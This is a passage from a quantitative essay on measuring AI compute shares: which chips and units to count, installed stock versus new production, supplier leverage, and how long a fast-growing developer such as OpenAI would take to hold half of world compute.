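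These differences leave little support for using half as a threshold for AI compute. The experience with smaller shares carries over better. Even in Bitcoin, where half has a mathematical basis, Hacking Distributed called on miners to keep every pool below 25%, and GHash's critics thought its 40% cap was still too high.

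## Half of which total?

Under Bitcoin's software, a miner's share is its fraction of all the hash power working on the chain. AI compute has no such agreed total, so anyone who states a compute share has to choose one first. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e, which was 9%, 11%, 15% or 28% of the total, depending on which total was chosen. People who agreed completely about OpenAI's chips could each defend a different one of these figures.

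The total depends on which chips it includes, the unit of measurement, whether it includes chips that aren't running yet, and whether it covers all AI work or only frontier models.

### Which chips count?

The cutoff that Dean uses for *AI 2027* is a total processing performance of at least 4,000 and a performance density of at least 4. Total processing performance is a chip's speed adjusted for the length of the numbers it works on:

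total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100's total processing performance is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's size, and an H100's is 19.4. To meet Dean's cutoff, a chip needs about a quarter of an H100's performance and a fifth of its density. Dean set the cutoff just low enough to include the A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021.

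Epoch AI counts the main AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, Intel's Gaudi line, chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and gaming cards. It thinks the AI chips it omits probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because people in the industry would be talking about any other company that had reached AMD's scale.

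The two methods count different chips. Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market, has a total processing performance of only 2,368, which is below Dean's performance cutoff, but Epoch AI counts it. Intel's Gaudi 3 is roughly as fast as an H100 on paper, which puts it well above Dean's cutoff, but it isn't on Epoch AI's list.

This hardly matters for the world total. Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million sold by then. If the chips Epoch AI omits were a full 10% of the true total, an actor with exactly half of the counted chips and none of the omitted ones would have 45% of the true total.

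Dean's cutoff barely changes the world total, but it could remove a large part of China's. It would exclude all of Nvidia's H20s. Analysts cited by Epoch AI think Nvidia shipped about a million of them in 2024. At 0.15 H100e each, these come to 150,000 H100e, and Chinese companies owned only about a million H100e altogether at the end of 2025. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, would narrowly clear the cutoff with a reported 4,493.

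### H100e, gigawatts or dollars?

China's share of the world's AI compute more than doubles if you measure compute in electric power instead of H100e. *Europe 2031* (2026), a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's data on chip owners to put that share at about 5% in H100e and 11.5% in gigawatts. These percentages imply that China's chips use about two and a half times as much power per H100e as everyone else's.

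A difference that large could move an actor across the majority threshold. If one bloc's chips used two and a half times as much power per H100e as the rest of the world's, the bloc would have more than half of the gigawatts with only 29% of the H100e.

*Europe 2031* uses gigawatts, which is reasonable for planning, because governments have to plan power stations and grids, and because it mainly compares Europe with the United States, where chips are equally efficient. Gigawatts also show what a country could run if it obtained better chips, since it could put them in the same buildings. But in a contest that depends on the chips each actor has now, gigawatts overstate the compute of whoever has the least efficient ones.

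Power figures are also easy to mix up. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 10 gigawatts, while *Europe 2031* gives about 30 for roughly the same time. Most of the gap comes from what each figure includes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only the chips' maximum power draw, and notes that a data centre needs roughly twice as much, including servers, networking and cooling. At the same ratio of power to speed, 20 million H100e would need about 13 gigawatts for the chips and 27 for the data centres. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts most likely covers its computing equipment but not the cooling. Its share would be about 6% of the 30-gigawatt total or 19% of the 10-gigawatt total.

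H100e has a weakness too, because it doesn't account for memory. To write an answer, chips have to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so they are often limited more by memory bandwidth, the speed of that reading, than by the speed of their arithmetic. When Dean estimated how many AI researchers a company could run, he switched from processing performance to memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each count as one H100e, although the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141.

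Epoch AI now has a second measure of compute, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models carry out long tasks. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold on this index but only 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the total by speed and 73% by the index. An actor with two thirds of the world's Blackwell chips and no other AI chips would therefore have had a third of the world's compute by speed and almost half by the index.

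The index may exaggerate this difference. It doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half of the predicted throughput. If all Blackwell chips fell short by that much and other chips didn't, Blackwell's share would be about 57%.

Money is the least suitable unit for a danger threshold, because companies pay very different prices for the same capacity. Dean estimated that in 2024 Microsoft spent $32 billion on AI servers and gained 800,000 H100e, while Google spent $22 billion and gained a million. Companies that buy from Nvidia pay its profit margin, which raises their share of spending without adding capacity. Google and Amazon save money by designing many of their own chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about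 $4,000, or roughly $6,000 per H100e, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000.

China's share also depends on which chips count as Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.7 million H100e, including the smuggled chips and rented Western cloud capacity that Epoch AI's 5% leaves out. That would be about 13% of a world total of 20 million H100e, or somewhat less of the larger total in April 2026, when ChinaTalk published the estimate. The world total already includes the rented chips under their owners' names, so counting them as China's raises its share without increasing the total.

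### Sold or running?

The estimate that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running assumes that chips take three months to install. Epoch AI estimates that only about 12 million were running if installation takes six months.

| World total, end of 2025 | H100e | OpenAI, with 1.74 million | Imagined actor with 7 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 8.7% | 35% |
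| Running, one-quarter delay | 16 million | 10.9% | 44% |
| Running, two-quarter delay | 12 million | 14.5% | 58% |

A delay of a few months matters this much only because the stock is growing so fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate a three-month delay reduces the total by about a quarter. If the stock grew by 10% a year, the same delay would reduce the total by only about 2%.

The shorter delay is more likely on the evidence so far. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But Epoch AI points out that vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers, so some chips counted as sold must still be built into servers and shipped. Problems with new designs can also cause delays. In early 2025, overheating reportedly held up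 many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months after cloud companies had received them. In its models, Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, with one quarter as the middle value.

Assuming the same delay for every chip can also mislead. Epoch AI imagines that two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running almost immediately. If the stock of chips tripled to 20 million over that year, about 11 million would be running by the end. Applying the typical one-year delay to every chip would give an estimate of less than 7 million.

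Whether the imagined actor in the table has a majority depends only on the delay, because its 7 million is a direct count of running chips, perhaps from satellite images or disclosed power use, while the world total is inferred from sales. If both figures came from sales, the delay would reduce both. Suppose the actor had bought 8.75 million H100e and had grown at the same rate as everyone else. It would have 7 million of 16 million running with a one-quarter delay, or 5.25 million of 12 million with a two-quarter delay, which is 44% in both cases. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from disclosed power, so OpenAI resembles the actor in the table.

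A company that grows faster than the rest has a larger fraction of its chips not yet running, so its share of running chips is lower than its share of chips sold. Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025. Google owned 25% of the chips sold but about 21% of the 16 million in operation, based on Epoch AI's central estimate that 3.4 million of its chips were running.

The total also depends on whether idle chips count. Epoch AI counts all the compute available to a developer, whether or not it is in use. ChinaTalk tried to estimate China's compute from the work its AI industry does, and got a minimum installed base of about 560,000 H100e. It reached 2.8 million only by assuming that about 20% of the whole fleet is operating at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not fully online. That assumption came partly from conversations, and ChinaTalk's range of 10% to 30%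 gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. A danger threshold should include idle chips that their holder could start using at once, but it should include chips in a warehouse only if the contest would last long enough to install them.

### All AI work or only frontier models?

Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading developers add up to about 6.13 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 28% of this frontier-only total, compared with 11% of all running compute. The other 10 million H100e ran everything else, from advertising to robotics.

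Epoch AI says frontier work has no firm definition, and some work is hard to classify. The recommender systems that choose what Meta's users see are large transformers, like the models behind chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. Google DeepMind may do some work for Google's advertising business. Epoch AI's central guess is that, at the end of 2025, Google used 46% of its running fleet for frontier and basic AI research and for running the resulting models, and Meta used 52%. Dean had assumed about 30% for both a year earlier. With Dean's figure, the frontier-only total would be about 5.2 million, and OpenAI would have 34% of it.

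Other choices lower OpenAI's share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the largest US developers so far, although the leading Chinese labs would qualify in principle. Dean put China's frontier development at about 3% of world AI compute in late 2024. If China's frontier development had the same share of 16 million a year later, including it would reduce OpenAI's share to 26%.

Cloud companies also use compute to offer a developer's models to their own customers. Epoch AI leaves this compute out for OpenAI, which didn't pay for it, but includes it for Anthropic, which did. Counting the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models might increase OpenAI's total by as much as 25% and raise its frontier share to about 33%, though OpenAI may not control those chips.

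A frontier-only share can also change without anyone buying or selling a chip. If the other four developers moved half of their compute to advertising, OpenAI's share would rise from 28% to 44%, and it would fall again as soon as they moved the compute back. Such a shift might matter to someone worried about a research race, since a rival that has stopped competing is no longer much of a check, but it would be a mistake to treat it as though OpenAI had acquired more chips.

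### Which total fits which fear?

If the fear is that one developer will win a race to build more capable AI, the frontier-only total is the most informative. Ideally it would cover only research compute, excluding the half of OpenAI's compute that served customers in 2025. H100e, which measures peak speed, is a reasonable unit while people do most of the research and use chips mainly for training and experiments. If AIs come to do much of the research, a developer's capacity to run them matters more, and the Inference Performance Index may be a better guide.

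In a race that lasts years, though, companies can shift compute from other work to frontier AI. Meta began a major push into frontier AI in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg promised its new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". So a developer with half of today's frontier compute may face rivals who could double their own frontier compute without buying anything.

For economic leverage, the relevant total is running compute that someone offers to customers or easily could, because a company has leverage if its customers would struggle to replace the AI services it sells. Meta had a large fleet at the end of 2025 but no cloud business, so a firm that lost its access to Google or Amazon couldn't have turned to Meta. A frontier-only total would also be wrong, because for many customers a good model that anyone can download and run on an ordinary cloud is an adequate substitute. The services are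 mostly inference, so a measure that accounts for memory is better than peak speed.

Where governments are involved, the location of the compute may matter as much as the amount. *Europe 2031* argues that other countries will hesitate to cut a continent off from AI if that continent has a meaningful share of the world's compute. This argument would be more convincing for chips in Europe than for chips a European company rents in Texas.

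For military use, the broadest total is probably best. A government at war could order companies to stop selecting advertisements and run its own models, so the chips' peacetime use matters little. Only running chips would help in the first weeks, so the 12 to 16 million total would fit that period better than the 20 million. The same government could install its stored chips within months if it had enough electricity, which is the strongest reason to track gigawatts as well. It would also have trouble using chips that its companies own abroad, which complicates estimates of how much compute the United States already commands.

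### Compute that rivals couldn't use

The argument for half compares one actor with a coalition of everyone else, so it seems natural to leave out any compute the coalition couldn't use in the contest. Excluding that compute has the same effect as giving the actor better software. If its rivals could use only half of their compute, the actor would match them with a third of all running compute. If they could use only a quarter, it would match them with a fifth.

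Excluding unusable compute makes sense only if the same test applies to the actor and its rivals. Suppose the actor has 5 million of 16 million running H100e, or 31%. If its rivals could use only 40% of their 11 million in the contest, they would have 4.4 million, and the actor would have a majority of the usable compute if it could use all of its own. But if the actor could also use only 40%, it would have 2 million, and its share would still be 31%. A company with customers to serve and advertisements to place faces much the same difficulty in freeing compute as its rivals do.

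Most recommender and cloud compute should probably stay in the total under this test. Much of it consists of the same Nvidia chips and Google TPUs that developers use for frontier models, and the main obstacle to switching it to that use is lost income. The case for excluding Meta's older custom chips is stronger, since each has only a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Chips without electricity are unusable for now. Chips that rivals have leased to the leading actor are a worse problem, because the leader may be using them itself. They should count as the leader's until the owners can take them back.

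The most defensible general-purpose total is all running AI compute, measured in H100e with a one-quarter delay. That total was about 16 million H100e at the end of 2025. The frontier-only share can supplement it as an earlier but noisier signal. People should choose a total before calculating anyone's share. Otherwise, a critic can narrow the total until a company's share passes half, or the company can widen it until its share falls below half.

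## Should the share be counted in installed chips or in new production?

The 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 are a stock, the compute that exists at one date. New production is a flow, the compute that chipmakers deliver over a period such as a year. If an actor has a small share of the stock but takes a large share of new production, its share of the stock will rise. The speed of that rise depends on how fast the world's stock is growing.

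### How new chips become a share of the stock

Suppose the stock multiplies by G each year and nobody retires any chips. For every 1 H100e at the start of the year there are G at the end, of which G − 1 are new. The fraction of the stock that is less than a year old is therefore:

(G − 1) ÷ G = 1 − 1/G

If the stock of chips triples each year, two thirds of it is less than a year old, but if it grows by a quarter each year, only a fifth is. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 16.5 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of September 2025, up from 5 million a year earlier. The stock had grown 3.3-fold, so 70% of it was less than a year old.

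Now suppose an actor starts with a share s of the stock and takes a constant fraction f of new chips. If the stock starts at 1, it reaches G^t after t years, and G^t − 1 of that is new. The actor has s + f × (G^t − 1). Dividing by G^t gives its share:

share after t years = f − (f − s) ÷ G^t

An actor's share of installed chips moves from its starting share, s, towards its share of new chips, f, quickly at first and then more slowly. An actor that starts with 10% and takes 60% of new chips reaches half when the world's stock is five times its original size. That takes about 1.5 years if the stock triples each year (G = 3), but about 7.2 years if it grows by 25% a year (G = 1.25).

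| Fraction of new chips taken, starting from 10% of the stock | Growth in world stock before the actor reaches half | Years if G = 3 | Years if G = 2.5 | Years if G = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 41-fold | 3.4 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| 60% | 5-fold | 1.5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 75% | 2.6-fold | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 1.8-fold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

An actor that starts with less than half of installed chips can't reach a majority through new production if it never takes more than half of new chips.

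The current value of G is probably between 2.5 and 3. The stock tripled in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If that continues, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate. Dean expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. But he measured production by chip area, and he also expected speed per unit of area to grow about 1.35-fold a year. Together these make compute grow about 1.7-fold a year, so even his forecast implies faster growth than a G of 1.25.

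The same arithmetic gives the fraction of new chips an owner has been taking. Epoch AI estimates that Google's fleet grew 3.7-fold in 2025, to about 5 million H100e, while the world's stock tripled to 20 million. Google therefore took about 3.6 million of the 13.3 million H100e sold that year, or 27%. If it kept taking that fraction, its owner share would level off at 27%, only slightly above the 25% it already had.

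### What happens when old chips retire

Retirement brings an actor's share closer to its fraction of new chips sooner. Suppose every holder retires a fraction d of its older chips each year, and production is high enough to replace them and still multiply the total by G. Then:

share after t years = f − (f − s) × ((1 − d) ÷ G)^t

If 20% of installed chips are retired each year (d = 20%), the actor that starts with 10% of the stock and takes 60% of new chips passes half of the stock sooner. It takes 1.2 years instead of 1.5 when the stock triples each year (G = 3), and 3.6 years instead of 7.2 when the stock grows 25% a year (G = 1.25). Retirement reduces the share of an actor that depends on past purchases, because that actor loses old chips and gets few of the replacements.

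Holders mostly retire old chips, and a fast-growing stock contains few of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data gives a chip's typical lifespan as three to six years. If every chip stopped working after exactly five years, and the actor's original 10% included chips of every age, the wait would shorten by less than a week when G is 3, but by half, to 3.5 years, when G is 1.25. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its world total because it expects them to make little difference currently.

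### Who controls production?

Several companies already each have more than half of some stage of AI chip production. Nvidia has a majority in chip design. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for the five designers in its data and counts each chip under its designer, regardless of who bought it.

| Designer | Share of all AI compute sold by September 2025 | Share of AI compute sold from January to September 2025 |
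|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64% | 62% |
| Google | 17% | 19% |
| Amazon | 9% | 10% |
| AMD | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 3% | 4% |

The two columns are similar partly because most of the stock was new. If a company's share of sales had jumped from zero to 60% a year earlier, it would already have had 42% of the stock.

Google's chips have probably kept their share since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026. That would be about a fifth of total sales, the same share as before, if total sales had grown 2.5-fold from 3.9 million H100e a year earlier. OpenAI now has its own chip, which Broadcom has begun to ship, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

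Most of these designers depend on the same manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components cites analysts' estimates that TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. Virtually all high-end AI chips also use TSMC's CoWoS packaging process, which joins a processor to its memory. Industry reports put CoWoS capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, almost double that of a year earlier.

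The memory, called high-bandwidth memory, is made mainly by three companies. In April 2025 Dean put the market share of South Korea's SK Hynix at about 60%. Samsung and the American company Micron make most of the rest. Micron sold nearly $2 billion of this memory in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year. Epoch AI estimates the whole market at $9.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025, so Micron had roughly a fifth.

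ASML, a Dutch company further back in the supply chain, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. It has 100% of the market for the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the finest patterns.

### Why nobody says TSMC controls AI compute

An Nvidia chip can contain SK Hynix's memory and a processor that TSMC made on ASML's machines. Once Microsoft has bought the chip, none of the four companies that helped make it can decide what it computes. Yet if a majority of production counted as dangerous control, all four would have it at once, often through the same chips.

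In the formula, f is the share of new chips that an actor receives, not the share it makes. Nvidia designed 62% of the compute sold in the first nine months of 2025 but sold nearly all of it to others. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's cloud business mostly uses chips that Nvidia has sold and then rents back. Google is unusual because it both designs chips and keeps them, and Epoch AI attributes Google's position as the largest owner of AI compute to its own designs.

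These suppliers have something closer to a veto, like the United States' veto over some decisions of the International Monetary Fund. TSMC could stop most of the world from getting new AI chips, but that wouldn't enable it to train a frontier model. It would need chips, electricity, researchers and data, and it would lose revenue from its customers while it gathered them.

### What a supplier could withhold

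Suppliers still have considerable power over who reaches a majority, because they choose who gets new chips. Suppose Nvidia kept its 62% of production and sold everything to one customer that started with 10% of the world's stock. If G were 3, that customer would have a majority after about 16 months, even without buying from anyone else. Nvidia is unlikely to do this for commercial reasons, since it would have to abandon all its other customers and competition authorities would probably object, but a government that could give Nvidia orders might have other reasons to require it.

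A supplier can also cut a customer off. If an actor with 60% of the stock got no new chips, its share would fall below half in about two months with a G of 3, and to 20% within a year. With a G of 1.25, the actor would keep its majority for about ten months.

A supply cutoff would reduce deliveries only after a delay. Epoch AI assumes that packaging begins about eight weeks before a chip is sold, and that TSMC finishes the processor about two weeks before that. If TSMC refused new orders for a customer but completed the chips it was already packaging, deliveries would continue for about two months, and the customer's running fleet would keep growing after that as it installed them. An ASML embargo would take even longer to affect deliveries, because TSMC could keep using its existing machines at least until they needed parts or repairs that only ASML could supply.

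The best examples of withheld supply come from US export controls. Nvidia made weaker versions of its chips for China, and these brought in around 15% of its sales while they were legal. The US government banned two of them in October 2023 and their successor, the H20, in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that H20 sales fell from 54,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2025 to under 3,000 in the third. Nvidia had wanted to keep selling, so the US government had as much power to withhold supply as Nvidia did.

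The ban did not remove the H20s already in China, and Chinese buyers could also get chips from Huawei. Huawei's output was about 130,000 H100e a quarter in early 2025, roughly three times its 2024 level. That increase was larger than the H20 sales that China later lost. However, Epoch AI warns that its Huawei figures are rough, and H100e understates how useful an H20 is for inference.

Chips that a supplier holds back can also pile up in its warehouses. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once the US approved their export. They had more compute than SpaceXAI was using at the time. Whoever got them could have gained several percentage points of the world's stock of compute without waiting for more chips to be made.

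Disabling chips already sold would be much harder than withholding new ones. A chip designer would need a remote switch in the hardware, or control of software that the chips couldn't run without, and a careful buyer would look for both. The designer could more easily end updates and repairs, but the chips would keep working at first and become less reliable over time.

A fleet of chips could keep working for years after its owner was cut off from new ones. In September 2025, 70% of the world's AI compute was less than a year old. In a fleet with the same share of new chips, that 70% should keep working for at least two more years on Epoch AI's shortest estimate of a chip's lifespan, and for five on its longest. A shortage of spare parts would shorten these times. A cut-off would do little harm to an actor planning to use its chips in a contest lasting a few months.

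### When each measure misleads

Setting t to one year in the formula gives the actor's share a year from now as a weighted average of the two measures:

share in one year = (1/G) × share of stock + (1 − 1/G) × share of new production

The weight given to each share should depend on how fast the world's stock of chips is growing. If the stock triples in a year, an actor's share of new production should count twice as much as its share of the current stock. If the stock grows by 25%, the share of current stock should count four times as much as the share of new production. An actor with 10% of the current stock and 60% of new chips would hold 43% of the stock after a year in the first case and 20% in the second.

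The stock is the better measure of what an actor could do today, because models can only run on chips that already exist. It is misleading when an actor's access to new chips has recently changed. Suppose rival A has 60% of the stock and gets 10% of new chips, while rival B has 10% of the stock and gets 60% of new chips. A threshold based on the stock would flag only A, but B would overtake A once the world's stock doubled. That would take less than eight months if G were 3 and about three years if G were 1.25.

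New production gives an earlier warning, but it can be uneven over short periods. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in a single quarter of 2026, as newer and faster chips replaced older ones. Measuring only that quarter could have suggested that Google was pulling away from everyone else, so a full year's production is a safer basis. Contracts give a longer but less certain view. CRN reported that Broadcom told investors it would work with the financial firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Buyers can cancel or delay such plans, and chips not yet made shouldn't count towards anyone's current share.

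A large share of new production also adds little to an actor's share of the stock if there is hardly any production. Suppose a war or an earthquake in Taiwan stopped nine tenths of the output that would otherwise have multiplied the world's stock by 2.5 in a year. The stock would grow by only 15%. If it kept growing at 15% a year and no chips wore out, an actor that started with 10% of the stock and took 60% of new output would need more than eleven years to reach half. The largest existing holders would keep most of their share after a year without buying anything, and their rivals would struggle to catch up.

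## How long would a faster-growing actor take to reach half?

OpenAI was using 10.9% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, OpenAI would have half of the world's AI compute in about 5.3 years, in the spring of 2031. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year and everyone else's tripled, OpenAI would reach half in about 7.3 years.

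These figures depend on assumed growth rates that are unlikely to hold for that long. They are still useful for working out what would have to happen for one actor to reach half, and for checking other people's extrapolations.

### Outgrowing the world, or outgrowing everyone else

Suppose an actor starts with a share s of the world's compute. Its compute multiplies by g each year and the world total multiplies by G. Then:

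share after t years = s × (g ÷ G)^t

Setting the share to one half and solving for t gives the first time-to-majority formula:

t = ln(0.5 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ G)

For OpenAI, with s = 0.109, g = 4 and G = 3, this is 1.52 ÷ 0.288, or 5.3 years.

The second formula compares the actor with its rivals, who start with 1 − s and multiply their compute by r each year. The ratio of the actor's compute to theirs grows by g ÷ r a year, and the actor has half of the total when the ratio reaches 1:

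t = ln((1 − s) ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ r)

With r = 3, this is 2.10 ÷ 0.288, or 7.3 years.

The first formula fixes how many chips the world makes, so every extra chip for the actor is one its rivals don't get. In the example, the rivals' growth slows from 2.9-fold in the first year to about 2-fold by the time the actor reaches half. The second formula fixes the rivals' growth, and chipmakers also produce as many chips as the actor wants, so the world's growth speeds up from 3.1-fold to 3.5-fold a year.

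The first formula is probably more accurate for now. *Europe 2031* argues that the supply chain is already producing AI chips at close to its maximum, whoever buys them. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Over several years, though, a leader's spending could pay for new factories, which would make the second formula more accurate.

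The world's threefold growth in 2025 is the wrong number for the second formula because it includes OpenAI's own fourfold growth. Everyone else's compute grew about 2.9-fold, and with that figure the formula gives 6.4 years.

Both formulas also imply an enormous number of chips. If the world's stock tripled every year for 5.3 years, it would grow about 336-fold, to 5.4 billion H100e. Dean expected data centres to need 550 watts per H100e in 2027. Even if later chips needed half as much, 5.4 billion H100e would use nearly 1,500 gigawatts, about four times the 370 gigawatts that *Europe 2031* forecasts for all the world's AI compute in 2031.

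### When the new chips run out

An actor that took a constant fraction of new chips would see its share level off. An actor that keeps outgrowing the world needs a larger fraction every year. If the world's stock is 1 at the start of a year, G − 1 new chips arrive during the year, and the actor needs s × (g − 1) of them:

fraction of new chips needed = s × (g − 1) ÷ (G − 1)

If the actor's stock of chips quadruples each year (g = 4) while the world's triples (G = 3), the actor's share of the year's new chips must be 1.5 times its share of the stock at the start of the year. If it starts with 20% of the stock, it needs 30% of the new chips. If it starts with more than two thirds, it needs more chips than the world will make that year, so it can't keep growing at that rate.

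Epoch AI uses these growth rates in what it calls a naive illustration. OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. The table gives the year-by-year results under the same assumptions.

| Year | Share at the start | Fraction of the year's new chips needed | Growth left for everyone else |
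|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 1.3-fold |
| 6 | 84% | 126% | Impossible |

The illustration can't continue much past five years, because in the fifth year the two companies would already take 95% of the world's new chips, leaving 5% for Google, Meta, China and everyone else. If the rest of the world, rather than the world as a whole, tripled its compute each year, the two companies would have 51% of the world's compute after five years instead of 84%.

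Epoch AI uses the illustration to ask what happens when the leading developers run out of compute to take from other users. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Spending on this scale already takes most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits. A fast-growing developer may therefore slow down well before it needs every new chip.

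OpenAI and Anthropic are also competitors, so their combined share doesn't give either one a majority. If each quadrupled its compute every year from its position at the end of 2025, after five years OpenAI would have 46% of world AI compute and Anthropic 31%. To quadruple again the next year, they would together need 116% of that year's new chips. OpenAI could therefore reach half in 5.3 years only if Anthropic fell behind that growth rate.

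The estimate for Google depends heavily on what you assume will stay constant. If Google's fleet and the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at their 2025 rates, Google would own half of the stock in about 3.3 years. If it instead kept taking the same fraction of new chips, its share would never exceed 27%. One year of data is not enough to know which to expect.

The limit on new chips is less strict for a company that rents, because it can also take over chips that others are already using. Epoch AI points out that long-term contracts commit much of the world's compute, but that the top developers may be able to buy out some of those contracts.

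### How fast is the total growing?

Estimates of world AI compute growth range from about 2.3-fold to 3.3-fold a year, partly because they cover different periods and chips. For each estimate, the last column below shows how long OpenAI would take to reach half if its compute kept quadrupling.

| Estimate | Growth a year | Years to half |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: all tracked AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7.9 |
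| Epoch AI: world stock, 2025 | 3-fold | 5.3 |
| Epoch AI: computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI: new chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI: Nvidia chips only, since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 2.8 |
| Dean: forecast to the end of 2027 | 2.25-fold | 2.6 |

The answer varies threefold because it depends on the gap between two growth rates, and a small change in either rate can change the gap a lot. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the slowdown isn't statistically significant. It might also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

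OpenAI's growth rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's alternative estimates, based on OpenAI's cloud bill, are 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later, which implies only 3.2-fold growth in 2025. If world compute triples each year, OpenAI would take about 20 years to reach half of it at that rate.

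It is just as unclear how long Anthropic would take. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold in 2025, from 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million. At that rate, Anthropic would reach half of world compute in about three years, well before OpenAI. But the 2024 estimate is based on Anthropic's cloud spending and the 2025 estimate mostly on an OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity, so some of the growth may come from the change of method. Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew only 2.7-fold. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because it uses many of Amazon's and Google's own chips.

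Company plans give a rough guide to the next two years. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts at the end of that year as an illustration. Reaching that from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would require 2.5-fold growth a year. OpenAI's compute has recently grown about a third faster than its power, because newer chips do more computation per watt, so the same plan implies about 3.3-fold annual growth in H100e. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, OpenAI would have about 18% of it at the end of 2027. At those rates, OpenAI would reach half about six years after the end of 2025.

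### What *AI 2027* expected

Dean made a similar calculation in April 2025 for the *AI 2027* scenario. He forecast that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share about 1.5-fold a year, so the company's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year (2.25 × 1.5). He based the world's rate on yearly increases of 1.35-fold in chip efficiency and 1.65-fold in the total area of chips produced, the latter limited mainly by advanced packaging and memory. For illustration, he assumed OpenAI would stay in the lead and go from 5% of the total at the end of 2024 to 20% three years later.

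His forecast for the end of 2025 was quite accurate. His world total of 18 million H100e was only slightly low. He gave the leading company 9% of that around the end of the year, or about 1.6 million H100e, compared with Epoch AI's 1.74 million for OpenAI.

The growth rates match less well. Dean forecast that world compute would double in 2025, while Epoch AI reports that it tripled. Most of that gap arises because Dean thought the world already had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million. OpenAI's share of running compute grew 1.4-fold over the year, from about 8% to 10.9%. Dean uses 1.5 in his summary and 1.4 in a later passage, so his forecast of the share has held up well so far.

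The total may exceed his forecast in 2026. If full-year sales were 2.5 times those of 2025, the world would have bought about 53 million H100e by the end of the year, a third more than the 40 million he expected.

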